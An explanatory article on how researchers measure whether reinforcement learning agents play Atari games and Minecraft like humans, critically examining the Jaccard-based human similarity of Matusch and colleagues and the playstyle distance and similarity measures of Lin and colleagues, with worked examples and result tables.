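# Measuring how closely reinforcement learning agents play like humans in Atari and Minecraft

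## What is compared when an agent's play is compared with a human's

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that rewards or penalises the outcome, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has brought more reward. Video games are convenient for testing agents because they run fast and keep score, and researchers usually report an agent's ability as a score. Whether the agent plays like a person has to be measured separately.

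Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) explain in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* that game developers want computer-controlled characters that players find believable, while operators of games that ban bots want to catch programs that pass for people. Measuring how closely agents play like humans also matters to a scientific dispute. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) reported that two curiosity-like quantities, neither of which uses the game's score, tracked resemblance to human players more closely than the score did. They recommended such quantities to anyone who wants agents that behave like people. How far that advice can be trusted depends on what they compared.

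### What an agent observes and does

Most of the work uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs games for the Atari 2600 console. Three of its games matter most here. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of blocks. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy vessels, and picks up divers. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with many rooms, the player scores only after long, exact sequences of moves, such as those needed to reach a key.

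The software shrinks each colour picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and a typical agent receives the four latest pictures together so that it can detect movement. The agent then picks one action from a short list, which has 4 options in Breakout and 18 in Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. Many experiments add "sticky actions", where there is a 25 percent chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new choice.

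Treechop, the Minecraft task in the 2020 study, gives the agent an axe in a three-dimensional world and rewards it for collecting wood. The agent sees images of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from 10 actions. Turning the camera can replace nearly everything on the screen, which never happens in Breakout.

A state is the situation in which the agent chooses an action; in practice, the last few pictures stand in for it. A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour, a function π(*a* | *s*) that gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. A trajectory is the time-ordered record of states and actions in one stretch of play, starting with the first state, the first action and the second state. The state-visitation distribution gives each state's share of the total playing time. It can be computed from trajectories by counting, but the trajectories cannot be recovered from it because counting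 discards the order.

### Two training signals, and the agents that recur

Task reward is the signal a game gives for success at a task, such as scoring points or collecting wood. An intrinsic objective is a quantity the agent can maximise without task reward, because it is calculated from the agent's own experience. The usual comparison is with a small child who crawls about and handles objects without being given a task. One intrinsic objective increases when the agent sees rare screens, another when it learns how the game works, and a third when it has more influence over what appears next.

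The agents in the 2020 study cover both signals. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) maximises task reward. It raises the probability of actions that led to more reward and limits how much the policy can change in one training step. The two curiosity agents use the same learning algorithm but with a different reward.

ICM (Intrinsic Curiosity Module) rewards the agent for surprises. One neural network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers. It is trained by predicting which action was taken between two successive pictures, so details unrelated to the agent's actions tend to drop out. A second network predicts the next compressed picture from the current one and the chosen action, and the agent's reward is the error in this prediction.

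RND (Random Network Distillation) is simpler and has a similar effect. A network with random, frozen weights turns each screen into numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The second network's error is small on screens it has trained on many times and large on unfamiliar ones, and this error is again the reward.

Matusch and colleagues ran ICM and RND twice each, once on curiosity alone and once on curiosity plus task reward. They added two baselines that learn nothing. The random agent picks every action with equal probability. The no-op agent always chooses "do nothing", but sharks still keep coming in Seaquest, while the picture in Breakout hardly changes. In total, the study used seven agents for each Atari game, with 100 million frames of play apiece. Because Minecraft runs more slowly, the study used five agents there, without ICM, and 12 million frames.

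### Why score and resemblance come apart

In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who must reach her joey at the top of the screen. Monkeys try to punch her and throw coconuts at her, and she scores points for punching them. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), who introduced *HackAtari*, a collection of altered Atari games, found that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times the score of pursuing the goal in the game's manual, so agents that maximise score learn to fight.

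The researchers then removed the monkeys and the coconuts. The average score of their human players (at least three per game) rose from 2,344 points to 12,200, because nothing now blocked their way to the joey. PPO's score fell from 1,838 points to zero. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested a PPO agent trained on 200 million frames, twenty times as many as the first agent. It scored 13,525 in the original game and still scored zero in the modified one.

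So an agent can score almost six times as much as those human players without having learned what they treat as the point of the game. An agent that copied the human players perfectly would score around 2,300 points and would be considered poor by the usual measure.

Comparisons of behaviour cover what players do, but players can do the same thing for different reasons. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that trained agents place their own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle and not the ball. In the HackAtari tests, PPO won ordinary Pong by 16 points on average, but lost by 12.6 when the opponent stood still after each return. The human players lost by about 13 points in both versions. In the ordinary game, following the ball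 and following the opponent lead to much the same moves, so recordings of ordinary play would hardly reveal the difference.

Observers do not always judge more successful agents to be more human-like either. In a small study for *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of computer team and named the most human-like. A pure reinforcement learning team won 1.1 percent of its episodes and got five votes, while a scripted team won 13.3 percent and got one. The team that won most often (25.6 percent) also got the most votes, nine, so skill may well matter, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

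### Four things to compare

Whether two players are similar depends on which record of their play one compares. Suppose a game consists of a ring of eight rooms, and the screen shows the room but not the direction in which the player is walking. One player always walks clockwise and the other always anticlockwise, at the same pace. Both spend equal time in every room, so their visitation distributions match exactly, but they choose opposite actions on every screen and their trajectories run in reverse order. A spectator might judge both of them to be human, or neither.

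The screens visited are the easiest to compare, because this requires only recordings of the picture. Matusch and colleagues measured human similarity as the overlap between the set of coarsened screens that human players saw and the set that an agent saw. They did not compare actions, because the agents had played with sticky actions and the humans had not. Comparing sets ignores the order of events and the time spent on each screen, so a screen seen once for an instant counts as much as one seen for an hour.

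A second approach compares what the two players did on the screens they both reached. Lin's doctoral dissertation, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), develops measures of this type, including playstyle distance. The two walkers in the ring would come out as far apart as possible. These measures ignore everything that happens on screens only one player reached, so an agent that never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge could score very well by matching human actions in that room. *CogniPlay* (2025), which describes a model for playing board games, points out that even players of similar skill often depart from the most common move, so perfect agreement is an unrealistic target, and that matching moves is not by itself a measure of human-likeness.

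Comparing whole trajectories preserves both the actions and their order, but it requires deciding how to measure the distance between two states and whether the same route at half the speed counts as the same route. Random events, such as the appearance of sharks and divers in Seaquest, also soon make two games by the same person diverge. And the distance between trajectories doesn't measure how noticeable their differences are to a viewer. A constant slight tremor of the camera could add little to the total distance and still immediately reveal that the player is an agent.

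The remaining option is to measure human-likeness, the degree to which people who watch the play judge it to be human. Despite the similar name, this is a different property from the overlap of screens. Observers can consider anything visible, including things nobody thought to put into a formula, but they cannot see why a player acts, so the Pong agent might pass as human. Their accuracy also depends on how they view the play. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite an experiment in which judges assessed bots more accurately from a third-person view than from the bot's own view. They add that very simple games give judges too little evidence, since in rock-paper-scissors, for example, random choice is a good human strategy.

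### Which humans, and under what conditions

The standard for "human play" depends on decisions made by whoever collected the recordings.

Human players differ most obviously in skill, though age and temperament also matter. Świechowski and Ślęzak report research on the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004* in which skill separated players' behaviour more than any other factor, so much that weak players were statistical outliers among experts. Świechowski and Ślęzak also expect observers to reject both extremely weak and extremely strong agents as unhuman, which suggests that the standard for human-like play is somewhere in the middle of the skill range.

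Recruitment determines which human players an agent is compared with. Blüml and colleagues hired about 130 members of the public online, aged 18 to 73, and let them practise for 10 to 15 minutes. They avoided professional gamers because such people may do well at any video game. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which compares learning in humans and in agents built on language models, paid 21 to 30 college students per game, offered extra money for the highest scores, and then selected the top one, three and five players. An agent that closely resembled one of these groups might not resemble the other.

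The instructions players receive are harder to see in the data and possibly more important. People left to themselves do things that serve no goal. Świechowski and Ślęzak give the example of *Diablo* players who run about drawing shapes with the trail of ice their character leaves. A bonus for the top score would presumably stop that. Matusch and colleagues used existing recordings and concede that they do not know what the players had been told, which could affect how far the players pursued the apparent task and how far they simply explored. This is a serious gap in a study that weighs curiosity against score as an explanation of human play, because instructions to score or to explore would tilt the human standard towards task reward or curiosity respectively.

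The controls differ as well. People have reaction times, their hands tire, and they use a physical controller. An agent has none of these limits, but it often chooses an action only once every four frames, and it may play with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. Some of the difference between the human and agent records will come from these constraints. The human recordings in the 2020 study are also much shorter, with roughly 250,000 frames per Atari game, while each agent produced 400 times as many.

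### How to tell whether a measure deserves its name

A measure has construct validity if it captures the property it is named after. A reading comprehension test lacks it if pupils can answer the questions without reading the passage. A "human similarity" score could likewise be precise and repeatable but mostly measure something else. Three checks help to show whether it does.

One way to check the measure is to try it on groups known to differ. Two sets of human players should come out closer to each other than either does to an agent that presses buttons at random, and an agent that does nothing should come out last. The 2020 measure does put the no-op agent last in all four environments. But in Seaquest, PPO earned about five times as much task reward as the random agent, while its overlap with the human screens was only half as large (0.0015 against 0.0031). Training for score may move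 an agent further from human play than random button-pressing does, or the overlap may reflect something other than resemblance. Matusch and colleagues write that outside Minecraft the random agent falls substantially below the other agents, but their table contradicts this in Seaquest, and also in Montezuma's Revenge, where the random agent has slightly more overlap than ICM without task reward.

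Human judgments can also be used to check a measure. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) calculated how far agents' trajectories were from human ones, then showed video clips to 22 people to see whether play that measured as close to human also looked human. If the judgments don't match the measure, it may still describe something real about the play, but it can't be taken to describe what people recognise as human.

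The last check is to change a setting that should not matter, such as how coarsely to shrink the screens or which formula turns two sets of recordings into one number. There is often no strong reason for these choices. Matusch and colleagues replaced their overlap measure with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions that also takes account of how often each screen occurs. The two versions correlated at 0.78 across agents and games, which is fairly high but still leaves room for an agent to rank well on one and badly on the other.

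## Comparing the screens visited

Matusch and colleagues compute human similarity, the 2020 study's measure, by sorting similar pictures into groups, called buckets, and comparing the buckets. If they compared raw pictures, two that differed by one shade of grey would count as different screens, and almost nothing would overlap.

### From a picture to a bucket

The program converts each picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 8 by 8 cells. In an Atari game, each cell covers roughly 10 by 10 pixels of the picture that the agent received. The program then reduces each cell's brightness to one of four levels, using separate boundaries for each cell. For the top left cell in Breakout, for example, the boundaries are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the distinct brightness values that this cell had in any agent's recording. Finally, the program gives each distinct coarse picture a number,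 and all frames with the same number belong to one bucket.

Four levels in each of 64 cells allow 4^64 buckets, about 3.4 × 10^38, and any player fills only a tiny fraction of them. Two pictures share a bucket only if all 64 cells match. If 63 cells match and the last one falls just across a boundary, the pictures count as no more similar than a full wall of blocks and an empty screen.

The list of brightness values contains each value once, however often it occurred. This keeps all three boundaries from falling on black when the background is nearly always black. The drawback is that a cell whose brightness hardly varies still gets four levels, so a change too small to notice on a television can move a picture into another bucket. The boundaries also depend on which agents took part, so adding an eighth could shift them and change the scores of the other seven.

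Matusch and colleagues show examples in which the player, the ball, a fish and a skull keep their positions after the image is shrunk. But the procedure doesn't remove the score counter at the top of an Atari image, so it may put the same situation in two different buckets if the scores differ.

Minecraft is harder to handle because even a slight turn of the camera can change many cells while the player's situation stays much the same. Matusch and colleagues acknowledge that their shrinking method is naive and doesn't account for what a picture means. They suggest training a neural network to do the grouping in later work.

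### The formula and its ceiling

Once every frame has a bucket number, the program goes through a recording and counts transitions. The count N_ijk is the number of times the player was in bucket *i*, took action *j* and arrived in bucket *k*. Dividing by the total number of transitions turns the counts into shares. Adding up the shares over all actions and all next buckets gives the proportion of frames that the player spent in bucket *i*, which is A_i for the agent and B_i for the human players. Human similarity is then

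S = Σ_i 1(A_i > 0 and B_i > 0) / Σ_i 1(A_i > 0 or B_i > 0)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The top line counts the buckets that both sides reached, and the bottom line counts the buckets that at least one side reached. This is the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union. It is 0 if the two sides have no bucket in common and 1 if they reached exactly the same ones.

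With *h* human buckets, *a* agent buckets and *c* buckets in common, the formula becomes S = c / (h + a − c). The index can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by that of the larger, because the overlap is at most as big as the smaller set and the union is at least as big as the larger one.

Suppose the human players saw 100 screens. One agent reaches 80 of them, plus 920 screens that no human saw, so its index is 80 / 1,020, or 0.078. Another agent reaches only 20 of the human screens, plus 30 others, so its index is 20 / 130, or 0.154. The second agent scores about twice as high although it missed four fifths of the human screens. Because the first agent visited 1,000 screens, its index could not have exceeded 0.1 even if it had reached all 100 human screens.

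Whether this ranking is wrong depends on how resemblance is defined. The first agent reached 80 percent of the screens humans visited, but only 8 percent of the screens it visited were among them. The second agent reached 20 percent of the screens humans visited, and 40 percent of the screens it visited were among them. The Jaccard index combines these two shares into one number, and a reader can't recover them from it.

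In the actual data, the sets can differ in size by far more than in the example, so a low score doesn't prove that an agent plays unlike a human. Atari has 250,000 human frames and 400 times as many from each agent. Minecraft has about 460,000 human frames and about 26 times as many from each agent. An agent that filled 10 million buckets in Breakout could not score above 0.025 even if it had visited every human screen.

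However, some of the published values are too high for this ceiling. Matusch and colleagues also report each agent's input entropy, which rises the more widely and evenly an agent's frames spread over the buckets. An agent that divides its time equally among *n* buckets has an entropy of ln *n*, and any uneven division gives less, so an entropy of H requires at least e^H buckets. ICM with task reward has an entropy of 16.64 in Breakout, so it must have visited at least 16.8 million buckets. With at most 250,000 human buckets, the index could be at most 0.015, but the published value is 0.0346. The Breakout values for ICM and RND without task reward also exceed their own limits. Oddly, all three agents have the same published value, despite their different entropies.

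The cause is unclear. The printed formula uses the natural logarithm, but if the program used base 2, the entropy would require only about 100,000 buckets and the conflict would disappear. It could also be that there were more human frames than the paper reports, or that the program computed the index differently from the printed formula for it.

### Where the human screens come from

For the Atari games, Matusch and colleagues took their human screens from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), a dataset originally made to give programs good examples for learning to imitate human players. It contains recordings of four people playing 20 games, along with their eye movements. The four were amateurs who already knew the games. They played in 15-minute sessions, starting the game afresh each time, and rested for at least 15 minutes in between.

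These people played more slowly than normal. An Atari game usually runs at 60 frames per second, but in this experiment the game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key. Holding a key down made it run continuously at 20 frames per second, a third of the usual speed. The whole dataset has 7.9 million actions in 117 hours, or about 19 per second, so the players seem to have spent most of their time holding keys down and playing in slow motion, though they could stop to think.

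Zhang and colleagues slowed the games down because people take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react. In their example from Breakout at full speed, the player should have moved the paddle left at once but did so 17 frames later and lost a life. A program learning from this recording would pair the move with the wrong picture. Slow play also tires people less and gives them time to look around a crowded screen.

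Slowing the games down had a large effect on scores. In Breakout, the players averaged 440 points in their 15-minute sessions, while two earlier studies at full speed had found human averages of about 31. In Montezuma's Revenge, the slow players averaged 38,715 points, compared with less than 5,000 in the earlier studies. The difference was smaller in Seaquest, where the slow players averaged 52,774 points and the earlier averages were 20,182 and 42,055.

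This affects the index because it changes which screens count as human. Somebody who scores 31 points in Breakout sees a nearly complete wall for most of the game, while somebody who scores 440 has removed most of the blocks. An agent that played Breakout like an ordinary person at normal speed might well overlap less with the Atari-HEAD screens than one that played like a patient expert.

The recordings also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues explain on the dataset's download page, *Atari-HEAD* (2019), that only some sessions blend each pair of successive frames to reduce flicker. Blending changes the brightness of anything that flickers or moves, so it could put the same situation into a different bucket. Each game also has a long run by the best player, limited to two hours, which in Breakout ended at the maximum score of 864. Matusch and colleagues don't specify which sessions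 they used. They used 250,000 frames per game, fewer than the dataset's average of about 397,000, so they may have left some sessions out. Including a long run would add late-game screens that short sessions rarely reach.

The Minecraft recordings come from players at home. For *MineRL*, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) set up a public game server, which people found through the usual server lists. Players consented on a web page and installed a plugin that recorded the messages between their computer and the server. The researchers could use these messages to reconstruct what each player saw and did, at 20 frames per second. The 460,000 frames that Matusch and colleagues used therefore amount to roughly six and a half hours of play.

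A Treechop session ends once the player has 64 units of wood. Every recording takes place in a new, randomly generated world, so a person does not see the same trees as another person or an agent. Any overlap has to come from different places that happen to look alike once the screens are shrunk.

Guss and colleagues also report that people on the server earned in-game currency in proportion to their reward, which gave them a motive to collect wood and not wander off. Most recordings in the full dataset are at expert level, judged by how fast players with at least five years of experience complete the tasks. Atari-HEAD has no similar payment rule, but its procedure was designed to get the best possible play out of people.

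Neither dataset, then, records idle exploration, which partly answers the doubt that Matusch and colleagues raised about the players' instructions. MineRL does contain freer play in its Survival recordings, where people chose their own goals and received currency only for the time they played, because the researchers did not want to impose an artificial reward. Those recordings would have provided a standard less tied to a task, but the 2020 study used only Treechop.

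### What drops out of the comparison

The transition counts include actions, but the index sums over them. This avoids an unfair comparison of button presses, since only the agents played with sticky actions. Sticky actions still affect the index, though, because they influence where the agent ends up. A submarine that keeps moving for a moment too long ends up in a different place, and the resulting screen goes into the agent's set.

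The index also does not depend on the order of the screens, so playing an agent's recording backwards would not change it. Because each bucket comes from a single picture, a rising Breakout ball and a falling one can share a bucket, although the player only has to be under the falling one.

Ignoring how often each screen appears has the largest consequences, because the recordings differ in length. If an agent has learned the human players' policy perfectly, and a screen appears on average once in a million frames under this policy, the agent will see it about a hundred times in 100 million frames. The chance that it appears at all in 250,000 human frames is only about 22 percent. The agent's set will therefore fill up with rare screens that are missing from the human set only because the people stopped playing sooner. A perfect copy of the human players would get an index well below 1, and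 its index would eventually fall if it kept playing. The study gave every agent the same number of frames in a game, which makes the agents easier to compare with one another but does not solve this problem.

### Learning and learned behaviour

Matusch and colleagues compute the index over an agent's whole training history, so every screen the agent ever reached stays in its set. If PPO plays aimlessly for its first few million frames and then learns to play exactly like a person, the screens from that early period still count. An agent that explores widely at first and ends up hiding in a corner may likewise have a fairly high index.

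The human data includes no such learning period, at least in the Atari games, because the players were familiar with the games before recording started. The index therefore compares an agent's entire training with the play of people who had already learned the games, so it reflects how the agent learned as much as how it plays now.

Matusch and colleagues write that the transition counts fully describe a recording if both the game and the agent are Markovian, meaning that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. An agent in training doesn't meet this condition, because it will respond differently to the same screen after a million more frames. Averaging over its history produces a mixture of policies that may not resemble any policy the agent followed.

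The choice suits the study's main purpose of judging exploration, which takes place during training. To support a claim that agents behave like people, it would be better to fix the policy after training and record about as many frames as the people played. This would also reduce the difference in set sizes.

### A version that counts time

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the alternative that Matusch and colleagues tried, uses the shares A_i and B_i themselves and not just whether they are above zero. It starts from the average of the two players, M_i = (A_i + B_i) / 2, and measures how far each of them is from this average:

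D = ½ Σ_i A_i ln(A_i / M_i) + ½ Σ_i B_i ln(B_i / M_i)

A bucket that a player never reached adds nothing to that player's sum. D is 0 if both sides divide their time among the buckets in the same way, and ln 2, about 0.69, if they have no bucket in common. A larger D means less resemblance, so its sign has to change before it can serve as a similarity score. The paper reports positive correlations between this version and the Jaccard index, so it presumably makes that change.

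The first agent in the worked example, which visited 80 human screens and 920 others, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the people divided their time equally among their 100 screens, and the agent divides its time equally within each of its two groups. If the agent spends 98 percent of its time on the 80 shared screens, D is 0.08. If it spends 98 percent on the other 920, D is 0.65, close to the maximum. The Jaccard index is 0.078 in both cases.

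The two versions correlate at 0.78, so each accounts for about 61 percent of the variation in the other. The choice between them particularly affects the measure's correlation with task reward. The version with frequencies seems better for measuring resemblance, because rare accidents have little effect on it and a perfect copy of the human players would score close to them if both recordings were long enough.

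It keeps the other weaknesses, because the shares still cover the whole training history and come from the same buckets. If most frames fall into buckets of their own, as could easily happen in Minecraft, D will be near its maximum for every agent, even one that plays like a human. The time measured also excludes thinking time. When an Atari-HEAD player stopped the game for a second, the dataset recorded one frame and stored the length of the pause separately.

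### Random play against trained play

These are the human similarity values that Matusch and colleagues report for the two agents that learn nothing, for PPO, and for whichever agent came out highest:

| Game | No-op | Random | PPO | Highest of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.0000 | 0.0247 | 0.0317 | 0.0346 |
| Seaquest | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0001 | 0.0069 | 0.0070 | 0.0120 |
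| Minecraft Treechop | 0.000002 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.00004 |

The random agent and PPO have the same score in Minecraft, to the precision printed, and nearly the same score in Montezuma's Revenge. This counts less against the measure than it seems to, because PPO also earned the same task reward per frame as the random agent in both games. PPO had apparently learned almost nothing, so there may have been little difference in behaviour for any measure to detect.

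Breakout and Seaquest are better tests because PPO did learn in both games. In Breakout, it earned eight times as much reward as the random agent and its human similarity was 28 percent higher, which is the expected direction. In Seaquest, the random agent had the higher human similarity. The people recorded there were skilled players who shot sharks and picked up divers for tens of thousands of points. It is hard to believe that random button-pressing resembles their play more closely than an agent that had learned to score does.

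PPO may have settled into a narrow routine that earned points in one part of the sea and so missed most of the human screens, which would be a real difference from human play. Or it may have reached as many human screens as the random agent did, along with a great many that no human saw. In that case, the result might be due more to the ceiling than to PPO's behaviour. Publishing the two shares separately, as in the worked example, would show which happened.

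The results for Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge contradict the paper's claim that random play falls well below the rest outside Minecraft, and those for Breakout support it only weakly. In Breakout, the random agent ranks below every learning agent, but RND with task reward is only about 6 percent higher. The table gives one value for each agent and game, with no margin of error, so readers cannot tell whether a gap that small would appear again in a second training run.

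The no-op agent's input entropy in Breakout is zero, which means that all its frames fell into a single bucket. With one bucket, the index cannot exceed one divided by the number of human buckets. That limit is enough to put the agent last, and an agent that did something unmistakably human on one screen but never left it would score just as low.

The Minecraft values are based on very little data. The frames from one agent and the human players together can fill at most about 12.5 million buckets, so by the printed formula an index of 0.00004 means the agent and the humans shared no more than about 560 buckets. The ranking could therefore depend on a few hundred chance resemblances between different forests.

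The most useful addition to the table would be a row comparing one set of human recordings with another. Matusch and colleagues report no such comparison, although Atari-HEAD labels each session with its player. The agents' values of around 0.003 on Seaquest would be very low if two people playing the game had an index of 0.5 with each other, but fairly good if the two people had an index of 0.005. Matusch and colleagues have published their dataset and code, so another researcher could run this comparison without training new agents.

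## Comparing the actions chosen on matching screens

*An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2021) introduced playstyle distance, which compares players by their actions as well as the screens they visit.

The calculation uses recordings of two players, which pair each screen with the action the player took there. A program sorts the screens into groups of similar screens, called discrete states, and drops every state that only one player reached. For each remaining state, it compares how often each player chose each action, then averages the differences to get the distance between the players. If the players have no state in common, the distance is undefined.

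The comparison therefore depends on how the screens are grouped. The players have almost no groups in common if the grouping is too fine. But a grouping that is too coarse merges situations that call for different actions, so two players who would act alike in each situation can appear to disagree.

### Learning which screens to treat as the same

Lin and colleagues train a neural network to do the grouping. They start from a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), in which an encoder compresses the screen into a small grid of vectors. The program replaces each vector with the nearest one from a codebook, a shared list of a fixed number of standard vectors. A decoder is trained to redraw the original screen from these replacements, and their positions in the codebook serve as a label for the screen.

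An ordinary VQ-VAE still allows far too many labels. In the racing game TORCS, it found no states shared between two recordings. Lin and colleagues therefore add a second encoder on top that compresses the whole grid into a short row of cells, a design they call hierarchical state discretization. If each of B cells can take K values, there are K^B possible states. Their usual setting has 20 cells with two values each, which gives 2^20, or about a million, states.

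The network also learns to predict the player's action from the compressed screen. This encourages it to keep details that affect what players do, such as the position of a small ball. A network trained only to redraw pictures might lose those details in favor of the background. The input is usually four successive pictures, so the network can tell a rising ball from a falling one, which the 2020 buckets could not do.

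To see whether the learned grouping helped, Lin and colleagues compared it with plain downsampling, which shrinks each picture to 8 by 8 cells with 16 levels of brightness. They tested how well each method identified players. Each player supplies a reference recording and a separate query recording, and the program matches each query to the reference at the smallest distance. The match is correct if both recordings came from the same player.

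In TORCS, the 25 "players" were versions of one rule-based driver, with five target speeds and five amounts of random disturbance to the controls. The downsampled screens produced no shared states, because a car slightly further along the track changes the brightness of many cells at once. Accuracy was therefore 4 percent, the same as guessing. With the learned states, accuracy was 69.7 percent.

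Atari games vary much less from one run to the next, so even downsampled screens often match. Here, Lin and colleagues tested 20 trained agents per game, and guessing would be right 5 percent of the time:

| Game | Exact pixels | 8 by 8 downsampling | Learned states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 67.1% | 92.2% | 98.7% |
| Breakout | 59.1% | 59.9% | 93.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 71.0% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
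| Pong | 34.2% | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| Q*bert | 30.0% | 83.7% | 94.6% |
| Seaquest | 15.0% | 42.7% | 93.9% |
| Space Invaders | 30.4% | 56.1% | 79.7% |

Downsampling did slightly better in Ms. Pac-Man and Pong but did badly in Seaquest and Breakout, which are two of the three Atari games in the 2020 study. That study's grid has the same 64 cells but only four brightness levels, so it merges more screens than this baseline does, and the accuracies do not carry over directly. They still suggest that an 8 by 8 grid is risky for those two games.

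The number of states also affects accuracy, but adding states doesn't consistently raise or lower it. With the five TORCS speeds, Lin and colleagues got 79 percent accuracy when they put every screen into a single state, 69 percent with 256 states, 90 percent with about 65,000 and 66 percent with 2^64.

### Playstyle distance

For games played with buttons, Lin and colleagues write each player's choices on a state *s* as a list of probabilities, one for each action, and take the straight-line distance between the two lists:

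D_s = √( Σ_a (π_A(a | s) − π_B(a | s))² )

They describe this as the 2-Wasserstein distance, but it differs from the textbook version. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability between actions. The textbook version multiplies each amount moved by the square of the distance between the two actions, adds up the results, and takes the square root of the smallest possible total. If every action is one unit from every other, the distance is the square root of the share of probability that has to move.

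Suppose a human goes left 80 percent of the time on some screen and right the other 20 percent, while an agent does the reverse. Making the two match requires moving 0.6 of the probability from one action to the other, so the textbook distance is √0.6, about 0.77. The straight-line formula gives 0.85. Both formulas treat any two different actions as equally far apart, so pressing "up and left" when the other player presses "left" counts as much as pressing "right".

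The last step is to average over the shared states:

d(A, B) = ½ Σ_s p_A(s) D_s + ½ Σ_s p_B(s) D_s

Here p_A(s) is the proportion of A's frames on shared states that fall in state *s*, and p_B(s) is the same for B. States where the players spend more time therefore count more. In TORCS, accuracy across the five speeds was 91 percent with these weights and 76 percent when every shared state counted equally.

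Lin and colleagues also drop states that either player visited fewer than two times, because one visit is little evidence of how often a player prefers each action. In their small worked example, this rule removes two of the three shared states and raises the distance from 0.94 to 1.225. With short recordings, this threshold can change the result considerably.

### Turning the distance into a similarity

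Three years later, the same researchers introduced playstyle similarity in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2024). The new measure runs from 0 to 1 and changes the earlier one in three ways.

It uses several groupings at once, so nobody has to find the best number of states. One grouping puts every screen into a single state, so it just compares how often each player pressed each button over the whole recording. Another has the usual 2^20 states. The finest comes from the lower level of the network and has so many possible states that two screens usually match only if they are almost identical.

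The measure also converts each distance d into a similarity using the kernel function exp(−d). A distance of 0 becomes a similarity of 1, and larger distances give values closer to 0. Lin and colleagues derive this from the Weber–Fechner law, an old psychological finding about sensations such as brightness or weight, which says that people notice a given change less when the stimulus is already large. Their tests check how well the measure identifies players, not whether people would agree with its similarity scores, so "perceptual" describes the motivation for the formula more than anything they measured.

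Finally, it multiplies the average similarity on shared states by *J*, the Jaccard index of the two players' sets of states:

S(A, B) = J × average over shared states of exp(−D_s / D̄)

The similarity score equals the sum of exp(−D_s / D̄) over the shared states, divided by the number of states in the union. A state that only one player reached adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the denominator. D̄ is the average distance observed in the comparisons, and dividing by it puts games with different typical distances on a common scale.

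Suppose the human who goes left 80 percent of the time and the agent that goes left 20 percent of the time share only one of the four screens in their union. Without the rescaling, the textbook distance of 0.77 gives exp(−0.77), or about 0.46. Multiplying this by the Jaccard index of 1/4 gives a final similarity of about 0.115. The straight-line formula would give 0.107.

Rescaling can change the similarity a good deal. If the average distance were 0.5, the similarity would fall to 0.053. The similarity between the same human and agent can therefore change when the researcher adds other players to the experiment. Lin and colleagues also offer a version that needs no rescaling. It replaces the kernel with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the sum over actions of √(π_A(a | s) π_B(a | s)), and gives 0.8 on the shared screen and 0.2 overall.

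The kernel can rate players who share screens but never agree as more similar than players who always agree but share few screens. For the two walkers who circle the ring of rooms in opposite directions, the straight-line distance between their choices is √2 on every screen, so their similarity before rescaling is exp(−√2), or 0.24. Two players who act identically in every state they share, but share only one state in five, get 0.20. The Bhattacharyya version gives the walkers 0, which seems more appropriate for a measure of decisions.

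### How well the measures identify players

Lin and colleagues tested playstyle similarity on two racing games, TORCS and RGSK, the latter with human players, and on seven Atari games with 20 trained agents each. They report accuracy above 90 percent with 512 screen-action pairs per recording, which is less than half an episode in any of these games. This is impressive for a measure that doesn't rely on predefined playstyles.

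Some of the Atari recordings were too short to supply two separate samples of 1,024 pairs, so the query and the reference could contain some of the same pairs. Any shared pair makes the correct match easier, which makes the result less impressive. In Space Invaders, the original playstyle distance identified 79.7 percent of recordings correctly in the 2021 paper and 98.7 percent in the 2024 paper, with the same number of states and the same minimum of two visits. The shared pairs may explain part of that increase.

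The task was also very easy in some games. When Lin and colleagues put every screen in one state, leaving only counts of button presses to compare, they still identified 100 percent of the agents in Ms. Pac-Man, 99.9 percent in Q*bert and 82 percent in Seaquest. The same counts identified only 33 percent in Breakout and 25 percent in Asterix, so the match between screens and actions did contribute something in those two games.

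Identification only requires the correct reference to rank first, so Lin and colleagues also checked whether similarity falls gradually as styles become more different. They compared the TORCS driver with the lowest target speed and least disturbance to all 25 versions of the driver. Similarity should fall as target speed rises at each level of disturbance, and as disturbance grows at each speed, which gives ten expected orderings. Playstyle similarity matched nine of them, the Jaccard index alone matched five, and the original playstyle distance matched three.

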